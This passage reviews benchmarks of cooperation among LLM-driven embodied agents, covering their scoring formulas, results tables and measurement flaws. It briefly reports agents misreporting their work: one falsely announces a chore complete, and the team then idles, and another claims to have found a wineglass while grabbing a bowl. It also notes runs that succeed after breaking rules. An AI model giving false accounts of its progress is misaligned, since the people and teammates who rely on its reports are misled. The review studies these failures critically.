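Teams can be organized in three ways. Isolated agents send no messages. In peer-to-peer teams, each agent either broadcasts one message per round or joins a discussion that can run for several turns. In leader-led (star) teams, workers report to a leader, and the leader gives everyone one instruction for the next step.

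For parallel chores, agents split a total of 60 steps equally. One agent gets 60, two get 30 each and five get 12 each, so a team can't win just by taking more actions. Sequential chores always have two agents and 80 steps. They have no solo baseline because one agent can't enter all the rooms.

Besides success, Liu and colleagues measure how evenly the agents shared the work. If $s_i$ is the share of the completed subgoals that agent $i$ completed, and $n$ is the number of agents, then

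$$\text{division of labour} = \frac{1-\sum_i s_i^2}{1-\frac{1}{n}}.$$

Suppose two agents complete four subgoals. If one completes three and the other completes one, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the squares of the shares add up to 0.625, and the score is (1 − 0.625) / 0.5 = 0.75. An even split scores 1, and a split of four to none scores 0.

The formula's maximum score depends on the number of agents and subgoals. Two agents with three subgoals can't score above 0.89, and five agents with two subgoals can't score above 0.63, so averages over different chores or team sizes are hard to compare. More importantly, an even split can be accidental or inefficient. In PARTNR, the robot did about 60% of the sub-tasks in successful runs. A 60–40 split would score 0.96 under this formula, yet those pairs were slower than one agent.

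### Optional and necessary cooperation

The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the 15 models. The two-agent teams broadcast messages.

| Model | One agent, parallel | Two agents, parallel | Two agents, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 91.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2 | 77.1 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.4 | 93.8 | 61.5 |
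| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3 | 80.2 | 36.5 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 83.3 | 71.9 | 3.1 |

Each of the 96 chores is worth about a point, so GPT-5-mini's gain from a second agent is a single chore. The strongest models had little room to improve. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 22 points, too many to be chance.

Two agents can do better than one with the same total number of steps, partly because they can begin in different rooms and so walk less. They also have four hands between them, and an agent that gets stuck wastes only its own half of the budget. When Liu and colleagues switched off messages between the agents, two Qwen3-VL-32B agents scored 58.3%, the same as one, so for this model the whole gain in success depended on messages. Broadcasting also raised the number of tokens per step by about 55%, so some of the benefit may come from extra reasoning.

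InternVL3.5-241B solved 83.3% of the chores alone but only 3.1% when it had to hand objects over. It may be bad at cooperating in general, or only at this procedure, in which the agents have to meet and one has to wait to receive the object. Gemma 4 31B matched InternVL's solo score both alone and in parallel pairs, and almost matched it in sequential pairs, so a model can clearly learn the procedure from the prompt.

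Removing messages hurt performance most on tasks where agents had to meet. Gemma 4 31B fell from 83.3% to 71.9% on parallel chores, but from 82.3% to 17.7% on sequential ones. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 61.5% to 6.2% on sequential chores, and 90% of its attempted handovers failed. In CooperBench and PARTNR-Dialog, by contrast, agents often did as well or better without messages. The results probably differ because two agents must agree to meet at the same door to exchange a plate, but can tidy a house without agreeing on anything.

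A leader helped some teams. Gemma 4 31B's success rate was three percentage points higher with a leader than with broadcasts in both versions, a difference of about three chores in each. Its rate of failed handovers fell from 32% to 14%, but Qwen3-VL-32B's rate rose. GPT-5.4 did about as well without a leader. When Liu and colleagues put a strong model in charge of weak ones, the team completed nearly as many subgoals as an all-strong team but finished far fewer chores, so good instructions only partly made up for models that couldn't carry them out.

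### Larger teams

Liu and colleagues tested teams of up to five agents, using two models from the same family. The table gives the success rates, in percent, on parallel chores.

| Agents | Qwen3-VL-32B | Without messages | Qwen3-VL-8B | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 58.3 | 45.8 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 39.6 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 32.3 |
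| 5 | 74.0 | – | 45.8 | – |

They describe this as an inverted U, in which extra agents first improve performance and then reduce it. The larger model's improvement from one agent to two is well supported. Its drop of ten chores from four agents to five is suggestive but could be luck. The smaller model's decline is weaker evidence, since it lost only five chores from three agents to four and one more from four to five.

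The fixed budget probably accounts for part of the fall. Fetching an object can take six steps: walk to the room, walk to the object, grab it, walk back, walk to the table, put it down. An agent with 12 steps can make two trips if nothing goes wrong. If it needs 13, it can't deliver the second object, and a teammate with nothing left to do can't give it spare steps. A limit on time instead of total steps might move the peak to a larger team.

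Agents also got in each other's way more often. With five Qwen3-VL-32B agents, the rate of duplicate grabs, where two agents reach for the same object at once, rose to 57.4%. This appears to be the share of runs with at least one duplicate grab. The highest rate for any model in teams of two was 21.9%. A team of five has ten pairs of agents rather than one, so a large increase is expected even if each pair is no more likely to make a duplicate grab. Across all the parallel runs, the success rate was nine percentage points lower in runs with a duplicate grab than in runs without one.

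### What the agents told each other

Liu and colleagues searched the messages for keywords to see which kinds were associated with success. Requests for a specific action, such as asking a teammate to fetch the second apple from the kitchen, appeared in 57% of runs with parallel chores, and those runs had a success rate 12 percentage points higher than the rest. Runs with vaguer divisions of responsibility, such as "I'll handle the kitchen and the bathroom", succeeded about as often as other runs when the chores were parallel and less often when they were sequential.

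Such correlations don't show that a behavior causes success or failure. Parallel runs in which an agent corrected itself or a teammate succeeded 6.7 points less often than other parallel runs, but agents make corrections because something has gone wrong. When Liu and colleagues compared runs with the same number of wrongly grabbed objects, the ones with corrections succeeded 2.4 points more often. The finding on requests has the same problem, since agents may make more requests when a chore is going well.

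The transcripts also give some evidence on whether agents check a partner's false report or trust it. In one run, an agent wrongly announced that every item was on the bathroom counter and the task was complete. All the agents then waited until the steps ran out, although their prompt included a field for the team's current progress that they could have checked the claim against. Liu and colleagues found false completions like this in only 1% to 1.5% of runs, none of which succeeded. For parallel chores, they report a 73.7-point drop in success. That is nearly the average success rate, and runs in which a team stops too early are bound to fail, so the figure reflects how final the mistake is more than how much it lowers success overall.

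In another run, an agent reported that it had found a wineglass in a bedroom cabinet and was about to grab it, but it picked up a bowl. Two teammates, believing the wineglass had been found, went to look for a plate and a water glass, and nobody searched for the real wineglass. Liu and colleagues classify this as a hallucinated belief. The software may have contributed to the error, because the separate call that matches descriptions to objects is instructed to choose the closest candidate when unsure. If it had returned an error message instead, the agent would have learned that no wineglass was in view.

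### When agents have to search

The results so far come from agents with MECoBench's usual list of likely object locations. Liu and colleagues also ran the parallel chores without this list and raised the total budget from 60 steps to 80. The effect was enormous. The table gives GPT-5-mini's success rates in percent. (Their list of model versions identifies this model as GPT-5.4-mini.)

| What the agents know about locations | One agent | Two agents |
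|---|---|---|
| Likely locations | 90.62 | 91.67 |
| Likely locations, with 30% false ones added | 76.04 | 82.29 |
| No locations | 32.29 | 34.38 |

The pair solved 88 of 96 chores with the locations and 33 without them. Adding a second agent raised the total by one chore in the first case and two in the third. The solo baseline shows that GPT-5-mini mostly couldn't find the objects, and that a partner neither caused the problem nor solved it. Without that baseline, a researcher might take the score of 34.38% as evidence that the model can't cooperate.

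Cooperation can still help in a search. Of the nine models that Liu and colleagues tested without locations, Qwen3-VL-235B raised its success rate from 11.5% alone to 27.1% with a partner, while the other eight changed by between −2 and +6 points. The success rate also leaves out partial progress, since a team that finds six of seven objects counts as having failed. The average share of subgoals completed rose with a second agent for all nine models, for example from 63% to 69% for GPT-5-mini.

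Success under a fixed total budget also does not show the time that a team saves, as in the example of the key and the drawers. The pair in the table had 40 rounds and the single agent had 80, so matching the single agent's success would be a good result when time matters.

The choice of setting therefore affects what the benchmark can measure. If agents already know where things are, they have less reason to share what they find, which is one of the main uses of a teammate. When they know nothing, many score so low because of poor search that differences in teamwork are hard to see. The version with some false locations may be the most informative, because agents had a practical reason to share what they saw and GPT-5-mini completed six more chores with a partner than alone, a larger gain than in either of the other settings.

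### Wildfires, Minecraft and larger maps

Agents have similar trouble searching outdoors. *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) simulates forest fires that teams of firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters have to contain. The software supports more than 2,000 agents, though the largest teams in the experiments had 15. Four published team designs, all running GPT-4o, received text summaries of what each agent could see. The best design rescued all three stranded civilians when the agents knew where they were, but none of the designs rescued anyone when the agents first had to find five civilians on a larger map.

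They also did worse at putting out a fire than a team that did nothing. The best design scored −593, while the inactive team scored −520. The score subtracts one point for each tree destroyed and 20 for each agent lost, so a team could save some trees and still score lower by losing four firefighters. The result is therefore better evidence of recklessness than of poor teamwork.

Minecraft offers open worlds with more to build. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduced MineCollab, where agents cook, craft and build together. Their performance dropped by as much as 15% when they had to communicate detailed plans. *TeamCraft* (2024), also set in Minecraft, is one of the few benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' comparison that give agents images. It has 950 test cases for teams of two to four. The agents exchange no explicit messages, so the benchmark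 can test whether they respond to what they see each other do, but not whether they can explain a plan.

Difficulty finding routes can limit a team's performance even when every agent has a complete map. In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026), three agents had to defuse five bombs hidden in a network of rooms. Each agent received a written map of the whole network every turn, but could see a bomb only from the same room and had to report it in a shared chat. Teams of o4-mini agents scored the maximum 90 points on maps of up to 16 rooms but averaged 20 on a 100-room map.

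Gama and colleagues attribute the decline to difficulty with spatial reasoning over long map descriptions. But the limit stayed at 100 rounds, so even a team that planned every route perfectly would have had fewer rounds per room on the largest map. Running a conventional route-planning program on the same maps would show how many of the missing 70 points were achievable within that limit.

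## Measuring cooperation from the agents' actions

If a benchmark's designers decide in advance what the agents must do jointly, a program can score cooperation by checking the record of the agents' actions against those requirements, without a judge model. This avoids a weakness that *TeamBench* (2026) points out in MultiAgentBench's coordination score, which can reward work that satisfies a judge but fails a fixed check. *TeamBench* gives agents separate roles and counts how often they act outside them, so two teams with the same pass rate can get different marks.

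Counting conflicts, as Dongre and Hakkani-Tür did in their dialogue study, is even simpler, since a program can find them by comparing the two agents' choices at each step. But a team can avoid conflicts by staying in separate rooms or by doing nothing, so a fuller measure also has to specify what the agents should do together. COOP² does this by attaching conditions to each joint action, while CoCoBench has a formula for each of four kinds of coordination.

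### The conditions for moving a heavy block

*EmCoop* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) presented the first version of COOP². One of its two games comes from *CUBE*, in which agents push square blocks across a grid to the right-hand column. A block's weight is both its side length and the number of agents needed to move it.

To move a block of weight three, agents must meet three constraints. The participation constraint requires three agents, the spatial constraint requires them to stand at the same side of the block, and the temporal constraint requires them all to push in the same step. If the cells ahead are free, the block and the three agents then move one cell. A fourth constraint, dependency, covers whatever has to be true beforehand, such as having the right tool. It doesn't apply to pushing blocks but matters a lot in the other game.

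Let $p$ be the number of agents a task requires and $N_c(t)$ the number that meet constraint $c$ at step $t$. The team makes progress only if

$$N_c(t) \ge p \quad \text{for every constraint } c.$$

The program also records how badly each failed attempt missed. Yang and colleagues define the violation of constraint $c$ in one attempt as

$$v_c = 1 - \min(s_c, 1),$$

where $s_c$ is the degree to which the attempt satisfied the constraint. Suppose this is the share of the required agents that met it. If two agents push while the third is still walking over, the spatial and temporal violations are both 1/3. If the third agent is in position but waits a step too long, the spatial violation is 0 and the temporal violation is still 1/3. The log can therefore separate an agent that was in the wrong place from one that acted at the wrong time, without anyone having to read the agents' messages.

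The other game is MA-Crafter, the gathering game in which some resources need several agents at once. Each of these agents must be within one grid step of the resource and hold the required tool.

| Resource | Agents needed | Tool each one needs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1 | None | 1 |
| Stone | 1 | Wooden pickaxe | 10 |
| Coal | 2 | Wooden pickaxe | 25 |
| Iron | 3 | Stone pickaxe | 25 |
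| Diamond | 3 | Iron pickaxe | 80 |

A diamond therefore takes a long series of joint steps. Three agents must each have an iron pickaxe, and each pickaxe uses up one wood, one coal and one iron. A successful joint attempt gives the resource to every agent that took part, so a single attempt can supply all three with iron. But if only two have made a stone pickaxe, the attempt fails on the dependency constraint, even if all three are standing in the right place.

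### A clock that charges for talking

The agents think in parallel, and the game advances by one step only when all of them have a plan. An agent that finishes early waits for the others. If an agent receives a message while waiting or acting, it stops to read the message and decides whether to resume its plan or make a new one. All of this counts against the episode's time limit.

Yang and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the first, agents send no messages. In the second, a leader broadcasts instructions and waits for every follower to reply before making its own plan. In the third, agents send messages in turn, and each receives the earlier messages before sending its own to the others. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 in the block game. These scores are only anecdotal because the traces for this game come from single runs.

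| Team | Messages | Points | Steps taken | Decision time | Spatial violation | Temporal violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | None | 1 | 78 | 130 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Three agents | Leader | 1 | 52 | 215 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Three agents | In turn | 1 | 37 | 200 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six agents | None | 1 | 49 | 234 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Six agents | Leader | 6 | 59 | 324 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Six agents | In turn | 1 | 23 | 333 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

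Three agents that spoke in turn took fewer than half as many steps as three silent ones. But a team of six agents with a leader took more steps than the silent team, so talking doesn't always reduce the number of steps.

Counting elapsed time against a team is realistic, since a robot that spends ten seconds discussing a falling vase will be too late to catch it, but it also makes the scores harder to reproduce. A slow connection to the model would lower a team's score even if the agents made the same choices.

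### Why the silent team scored highest

In the game MA-Crafter, three GPT-5.4 agents averaged 809 points without messages, 267 with a leader and 182 when they spoke in turn. With only five runs per setting and large standard deviations, the difference between the two talking teams could easily be chance. The silent team's lead is less likely to be chance, since it scored about three times as much as the next best team, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

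The clock probably explains part of the lead, and poor leadership may explain some of the rest. In the March version, which used GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the leader of a three-agent team often gave several workers the same job, which is right for iron but wasteful for wood. On the hardest setting, agents recognised that a task had constraints but struggled to work out how to satisfy them, so a leader could tell its team to cooperate without being able to explain how.

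The silent agents also started with a lot of information. The prompt lists how many agents each resource needs and which tool they must hold. In the block game, every agent receives the positions of all the others and a list of the actions taken so far. Agents with this information have much less to tell each other.

The score doesn't establish that the silent agents cooperated better. A stone is worth ten points and needs only one agent, so a team could reach 810 points by collecting 81 stones without any joint action. Three agents that ignored each other and mined stone would beat a team that spent its time trying to assemble for iron. Judging cooperation requires knowing how many of the 809 points came from coal, iron and diamonds. A benchmark whose total was meant to reflect cooperation would have to award far fewer points for work that one agent can do.

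### Fewer violations can mean less ambition

The violation rates have a similar problem, because Yang and colleagues average them over attempts. Suppose one team collects 20 pieces of wood and attempts nothing else, so it scores 20 points with no violations. Another team tries for iron ten times. Only two of the three agents turn up on eight attempts, and all three turn up on the other two. This team's spatial violation rate is 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.27, but it scores 50 points and is the only one of the two that did anything jointly.

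In the block game, the six agents with a leader scored the most points but also had the highest temporal violation rate. The six that spoke in turn had lower violation rates on both measures but scored one point. One possible reason is that the led team tried to move heavier blocks, although a table of averages can't confirm that. Violation rates would be much easier to interpret if the number of attempts at each weight were reported with them. They help diagnose why joint attempts fail, but they are a poor way to rank teams that attempted different things.

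Since the program detects which constraint is unmet, it can also report this to the agents, which is the repair method in COOP². In the March paper's case study, the software attached a short report to each message from the leader, listing how many agents a task needed, which agents were taking part, and what the task depended on. Three DeepSeek-V3.2 agents then collected several resources within 20 steps on the hardest setting. That was a single run, so it shows that the method can work but not how much it helps. The reports also change what the score means, because working out that a third agent is missing is part of the cooperation under test, and the team no longer has to do it.

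### CoCoBench's four formulas

CoCoBench, from August 2026, applies the same approach to household chores. Its tasks come with images, like the chores that Liu and colleagues built for MECoBench, but each targets one kind of coordination. The 897 tasks are divided almost equally among four kinds. In the formulas, starred quantities come from a reference plan.

| Kind of coordination | Example | Construct score |
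|---|---|---|
| Task allocation | Put three items in three different places | $\min(1, M^*/M)$ |
| Sequential ordering | Fill a drawer, then close it | $q\,(1 - v/n)$ |
| Mutual exclusion | Slice two foods with one knife | $(1 - c/a)\,\min(1, M^*/L)$ |
| Handoff | Relay objects across a side table | $1 - \min(1, (o+w)/h)$ |

For task allocation, $M$ is the makespan, the time until the whole team has finished. If the reference plan takes eight rounds and the team takes ten, the score is 0.8.

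For ordering, $n$ is the number of operations whose order matters and $v$ is the number of ordering violations. The factor $q$ is 1 if the team never broke a rule and 0.5 if it did. With six operations, one violation gives a score of 0.5 × 5/6 ≈ 0.42. The first violation lowers the score by 0.58 and the second by only another 0.08, so the score mostly separates teams that made no mistakes from teams that made any.

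For mutual exclusion, $a$ is the number of times agents tried to get the shared tool, $c$ the number of collisions and $L$ the number of steps taken. Suppose agents request the knife six times and collide twice, in a chore with a reference length of 12 that takes them 16 steps. The score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{6}\right) \times \frac{12}{16} = 0.5.$$

For handoffs, some agents bring objects to a table and others carry them on. This relay is necessary because each agent's action menu contains only the actions for its side's part of the route. The number of successful handoffs is $h$, the number of times the table overflowed is $o$, and the number of times an agent waited at an empty table is $w$. Five handoffs with one overflow and one idle wait give a score of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

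To build the tasks, Chen and colleagues wrote 12 reference plans by hand and adapted them to particular rooms and objects. They kept a task only if the reference plan completed it legally and came close to the maximum construct score. This check, which many benchmarks lack, rules out chores that no team could do.

The table gives results for six of the 11 models. Each cell contains the success rate in percent, followed by the construct score.

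| Chores | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | Cosmos3-Nano-16B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 57.3 / 0.63 | 38.1 / 0.50 | 89.4 / 0.48 | 71.6 / 0.64 | 79.8 / 0.89 | 95.0 / 0.91 |
| Ordering | 90.2 / 0.96 | 94.7 / 1.00 | 47.1 / 0.71 | 3.6 / 0.44 | 37.8 / 0.64 | 4.9 / 0.45 |
| Exclusion | 96.5 / 1.00 | 93.9 / 0.99 | 75.7 / 0.93 | 93.5 / 0.99 | 1.7 / 0.86 | 1.3 / 0.73 |
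| Handoff | 94.2 / 0.99 | 85.7 / 0.99 | 40.6 / 0.70 | 61.6 / 0.77 | 0.9 / 0.44 | 0.0 / 0.18 |
| All chores | 84.8 / 0.90 | 78.5 / 0.87 | 63.1 / 0.71 | 57.6 / 0.71 | 29.5 / 0.75 | 24.6 / 0.57 |

A team can get a high construct score without finishing its chore. Cosmos3-Nano-16B, a small Nvidia model for robotics, completed 1.7% of the shared-knife chores but scored 0.86 on them. The formula gives shorter runs higher scores, and this model's runs were short because it tended to give up early. A team that requested the knife once, met no competition and stopped after four steps of a 12-step chore would get (1 − 0/1) × min(1, 12/4) = 1, the maximum.

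The averages also leave out runs with nothing for the formula to measure, such as a relay with no successful handoff. So for a weak model, the handoff score describes only teams that handed off at least one object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a high construct score doesn't imply success and recommend reading the two numbers together, which is essential for the weaker models.

### Success without following the rules

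Chen and colleagues also report how often a team's whole plan was legal. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 63.1% of runs succeeded but only 47.2% were legal, so at least 15.9% of all runs, or a quarter of the successful ones, reached the goal after breaking a rule. The gap was similar for Qwen3.6-Plus, with 69.1% of runs successful and 56.7% legal.

The two strongest models, by contrast, often obeyed every constraint and still didn't finish. Claude Opus 4.8's plans were legal in 96.3% of runs and successful in 78.5%, while GPT-5.6-sol's were legal in 91.8% and successful in 84.8%. These mismatches are good evidence that a final result can hide both bad coordination that succeeds and good coordination that fails, because a program found them without relying on a judge's opinion.

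Illegal actions are often less serious than the term suggests. The menus offered only permitted skills, and no failed run involved a forbidden one. The remaining violations are mostly broken preconditions, such as trying to put an apple in a cabinet that a teammate has just closed. The team can reopen the cabinet and finish the job in a few extra steps. Whether this should count as a coordination failure depends on the setting. In a kitchen it is a nuisance, but a robot that closes a furnace door on a teammate's arm could do serious harm.

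### One planner compared with several agents

All these results come from CoCoBench's centralised mode, in which one model controls every body, so they measure planning for a team rather than cooperation between agents. GPT-5.6-sol's 0.99 on handoffs, for example, shows that it can schedule a relay when it controls both sides of the table, but not that two copies of the model could coordinate their timing.

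Chen and colleagues tested separate agents by running four models on a balanced set of 240 tasks. The table averages the four models' results, with and without images.

| Who decides | Success | Construct score |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for all the bodies | 48.0% | 0.69 |
| Separate agents with messages | 39.6% | 0.65 |
| Separate agents without messages | 36.7% | 0.63 |

Splitting control among silent agents lowered success by 11.3 percentage points, and letting the agents exchange messages recovered 2.9 of those points. This comparison is the benchmark's most direct evidence about cooperation. Each figure is based on 1,920 runs, so the loss from splitting control is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain from messages, about 56 more successful runs, is less certain.

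The comparison changes two things at once, because separate agents have to guess what their teammates will choose and each sees only its own camera view and history. Giving every agent all the images while keeping the decisions separate would show how much of the loss comes from each change. Messages might also have helped more if they hadn't arrived a round late.

The prompt tells the agents to divide the work, respect dependencies and avoid competing for the same object or place. A team that does well has shown that it can follow this advice in a particular room. Thinking of these strategies without the advice would be a separate and probably harder test.

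Chen and colleagues conclude that coordination becomes harder as teams grow, since average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. But these averages match the results of the 11 models in centralised mode, where misunderstandings between teammates can't occur. A longer menu and more camera views side by side could explain the decline equally well. The weakest models' scores fell most, with InternVL3.5-8B dropping from 16.9% to 7.7%, while the strongest models' scores hardly changed.

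### Removing the images

On the same 240 tasks, teams succeeded 42.3% of the time without images and 40.6% with them. The construct scores were almost identical, at 0.660 and 0.655. As in EmbodiedBench's household tasks, removing the images did not lower the agents' performance.

The explanation is probably the same, since the menu lists the relevant objects and "find" takes the agent to them. CoCoBench also gives agents a live list of what remains to be done. The result therefore holds for agents with this kind of menu, but it is not evidence that a team could do without sight if it had to discover for itself what was in the room.

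Chen and colleagues infer that the main bottleneck is symbolic coordination among agents. The problem does seem to be symbolic rather than visual, since agents that fail equally often without images are probably not failing because of what they see. But their failures could also be ordinary planning errors. A third of the runs in this comparison used the single planner, which has no other agent to coordinate with. The weaker models also had trouble using the interface. Among the five open-weight models, 17.5% of runs ended because the model didn't follow the required format or procedure, and InternVL3.5-8B ran out of steps in 61% of its runs.

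COOP² provides no evidence about how much vision matters, because its agents read text descriptions of two-dimensional grids. The agents do face constraints on position and timing, but they always know exactly which objects are blocks and how heavy each one is.

### Whether the four scores are distinct

Giving a benchmark four scores instead of one is useful only if the scores measure different things. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all four formulas to each of GPT-5.6-sol's 897 runs and found that every pair of scores had a correlation between −0.10 and 0.16. They conclude that the four kinds of coordination are largely separate.

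The choice of model weakens this evidence. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 0.96 for ordering, 1.00 for exclusion and 0.99 for handoffs on the chores designed to test them. When almost every run gets full marks, the scores vary too little for a correlation to show much. Suppose each score is either 0 or 1, and that out of 100 runs, five contain an ordering mistake and five contain a handoff mistake. The correlation is −0.05 if no run contains both mistakes and 0.16 if one run does, so a single run can move the result across most of the reported range.

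Calculated from the published results, the correlations across the 11 models between average scores for ordering, exclusion and handoffs range from 0.67 to 0.82. Models that are good at one of these tend to be good at the other two. Task allocation scores correlate negatively with the other three, at between −0.25 and −0.43.

These correlations address a somewhat different question and cover only 11 models. Two distinct abilities can improve together as models get better, as reading and arithmetic do in children. But one would expect this pattern if three of the four scores mainly reflected general competence. Repeating the original test with a mid-range model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, would be more convincing because its runs vary much more.

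### Why strong models did badly at dividing the work

In task allocation, the agents only have to split up independent jobs. GPT-5.6-sol came ninth of the 11 models in success on these chores and Claude Opus 4.8 came last, though task allocation ought to be the easiest of the four kinds of chore. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, came first with 95.0%, but it solved only about 2% of all the other chores, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6-sol.

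The small models succeed at these chores because the chores require hardly any coordination. The agents never have to wait for each other or share a tool, so a planner can move the objects one at a time to where they belong. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89.4% of the chores with a construct score of only 0.48, which means it typically finished but took far longer than the reference plan.

Chen and colleagues do not explain why the strong models failed, but their other figures narrow down the possible causes. Task allocation accounts for about 93 of GPT-5.6-sol's 136 failed runs. At least 62% of its failed runs contained no broken dependency, no conflict over a place or object, and no attempt to use an object in an impossible way. The figures also imply that its failed runs were longer, averaging about 33 steps against 15.8 for successful ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the implied average is about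 38 steps for failed runs, against 16.7 for successful ones.

So these models mostly kept making legal moves, presumably until the step budget ran out. They may have checked too much, searched for something they couldn't find, or misread one of the goals. The problem may also be limited to one type of chore. This group has only three types, and one combines putting away food with turning off a light switch, which is quite unlike the rest of the job. Separate results for each type would show whether the weakness is general. Without them, it is too early to say that strong models can't divide work.

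The construct score is ambiguous in centralised mode because it depends on what the makespan counts. When the planner moves one agent at a time, splitting the jobs evenly takes as many turns as giving them all to one agent. If the makespan counts these turns, the score measures wasted moves. The formula can reward a good division of labour only if the makespan counts something like the busiest agent's actions.

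### Who decides what good coordination looks like

Any score of this kind depends on the quality of its reference. For task allocation, Chen and colleagues checked by hand that no plan using the available skills could finish sooner than the reference. They make no such claim for the other three kinds of task. This affects the knife chores most, because their formula divides the length of the reference plan by the length of the team's. If the reference takes 12 steps when 9 would be enough, a team that also takes 12 still gets full marks for speed.

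*TandemBench* (Li, Feng and Qin, 2026) avoids this by having a program search for the best plan. The benchmark uses the kitchens of Collab-Overcooked and selects moments when a wrong choice, such as fetching plates before handing over an ingredient, makes the team take at least three extra steps. A model sees the whole kitchen and chooses among four joint plans, only one of which is optimal. Qwen3.8-27B did best, choosing correctly 82.8% of the time.

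In a second test, the model had to say whether a better plan existed than any of those listed. Qwen3.8-27B was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the specialised decision models that Li and colleagues tested gave the same answer whether or not the best plan was on the list. The benchmark has a more reliable standard than CoCoBench, but it tests something narrower, because one model judges finished plans and doesn't carry them out with a partner. Exact search also becomes much harder with more agents or a larger house.

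Even an optimal reference can't cover every good way to work together. A team that found a second knife in another room, for example, would avoid the competition that the vegetable-cutting chore was meant to create. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the method and the division of work open. Its 48 business and software tasks have parts that depend on one another or change the same records, and a program checks the final files and records.

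That freedom again makes the final results hard to interpret. No system completed more than three of the 48 tasks. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, the best of four team designs achieved 22.6% of the possible progress, a single agent achieved 17.7%, and the other three designs each achieved less than 10%. The three weaker teams may have coordinated badly, or spent their effort on planning and never got to the work. The final files don't show which happened, but a log of which agents read and changed each record could.
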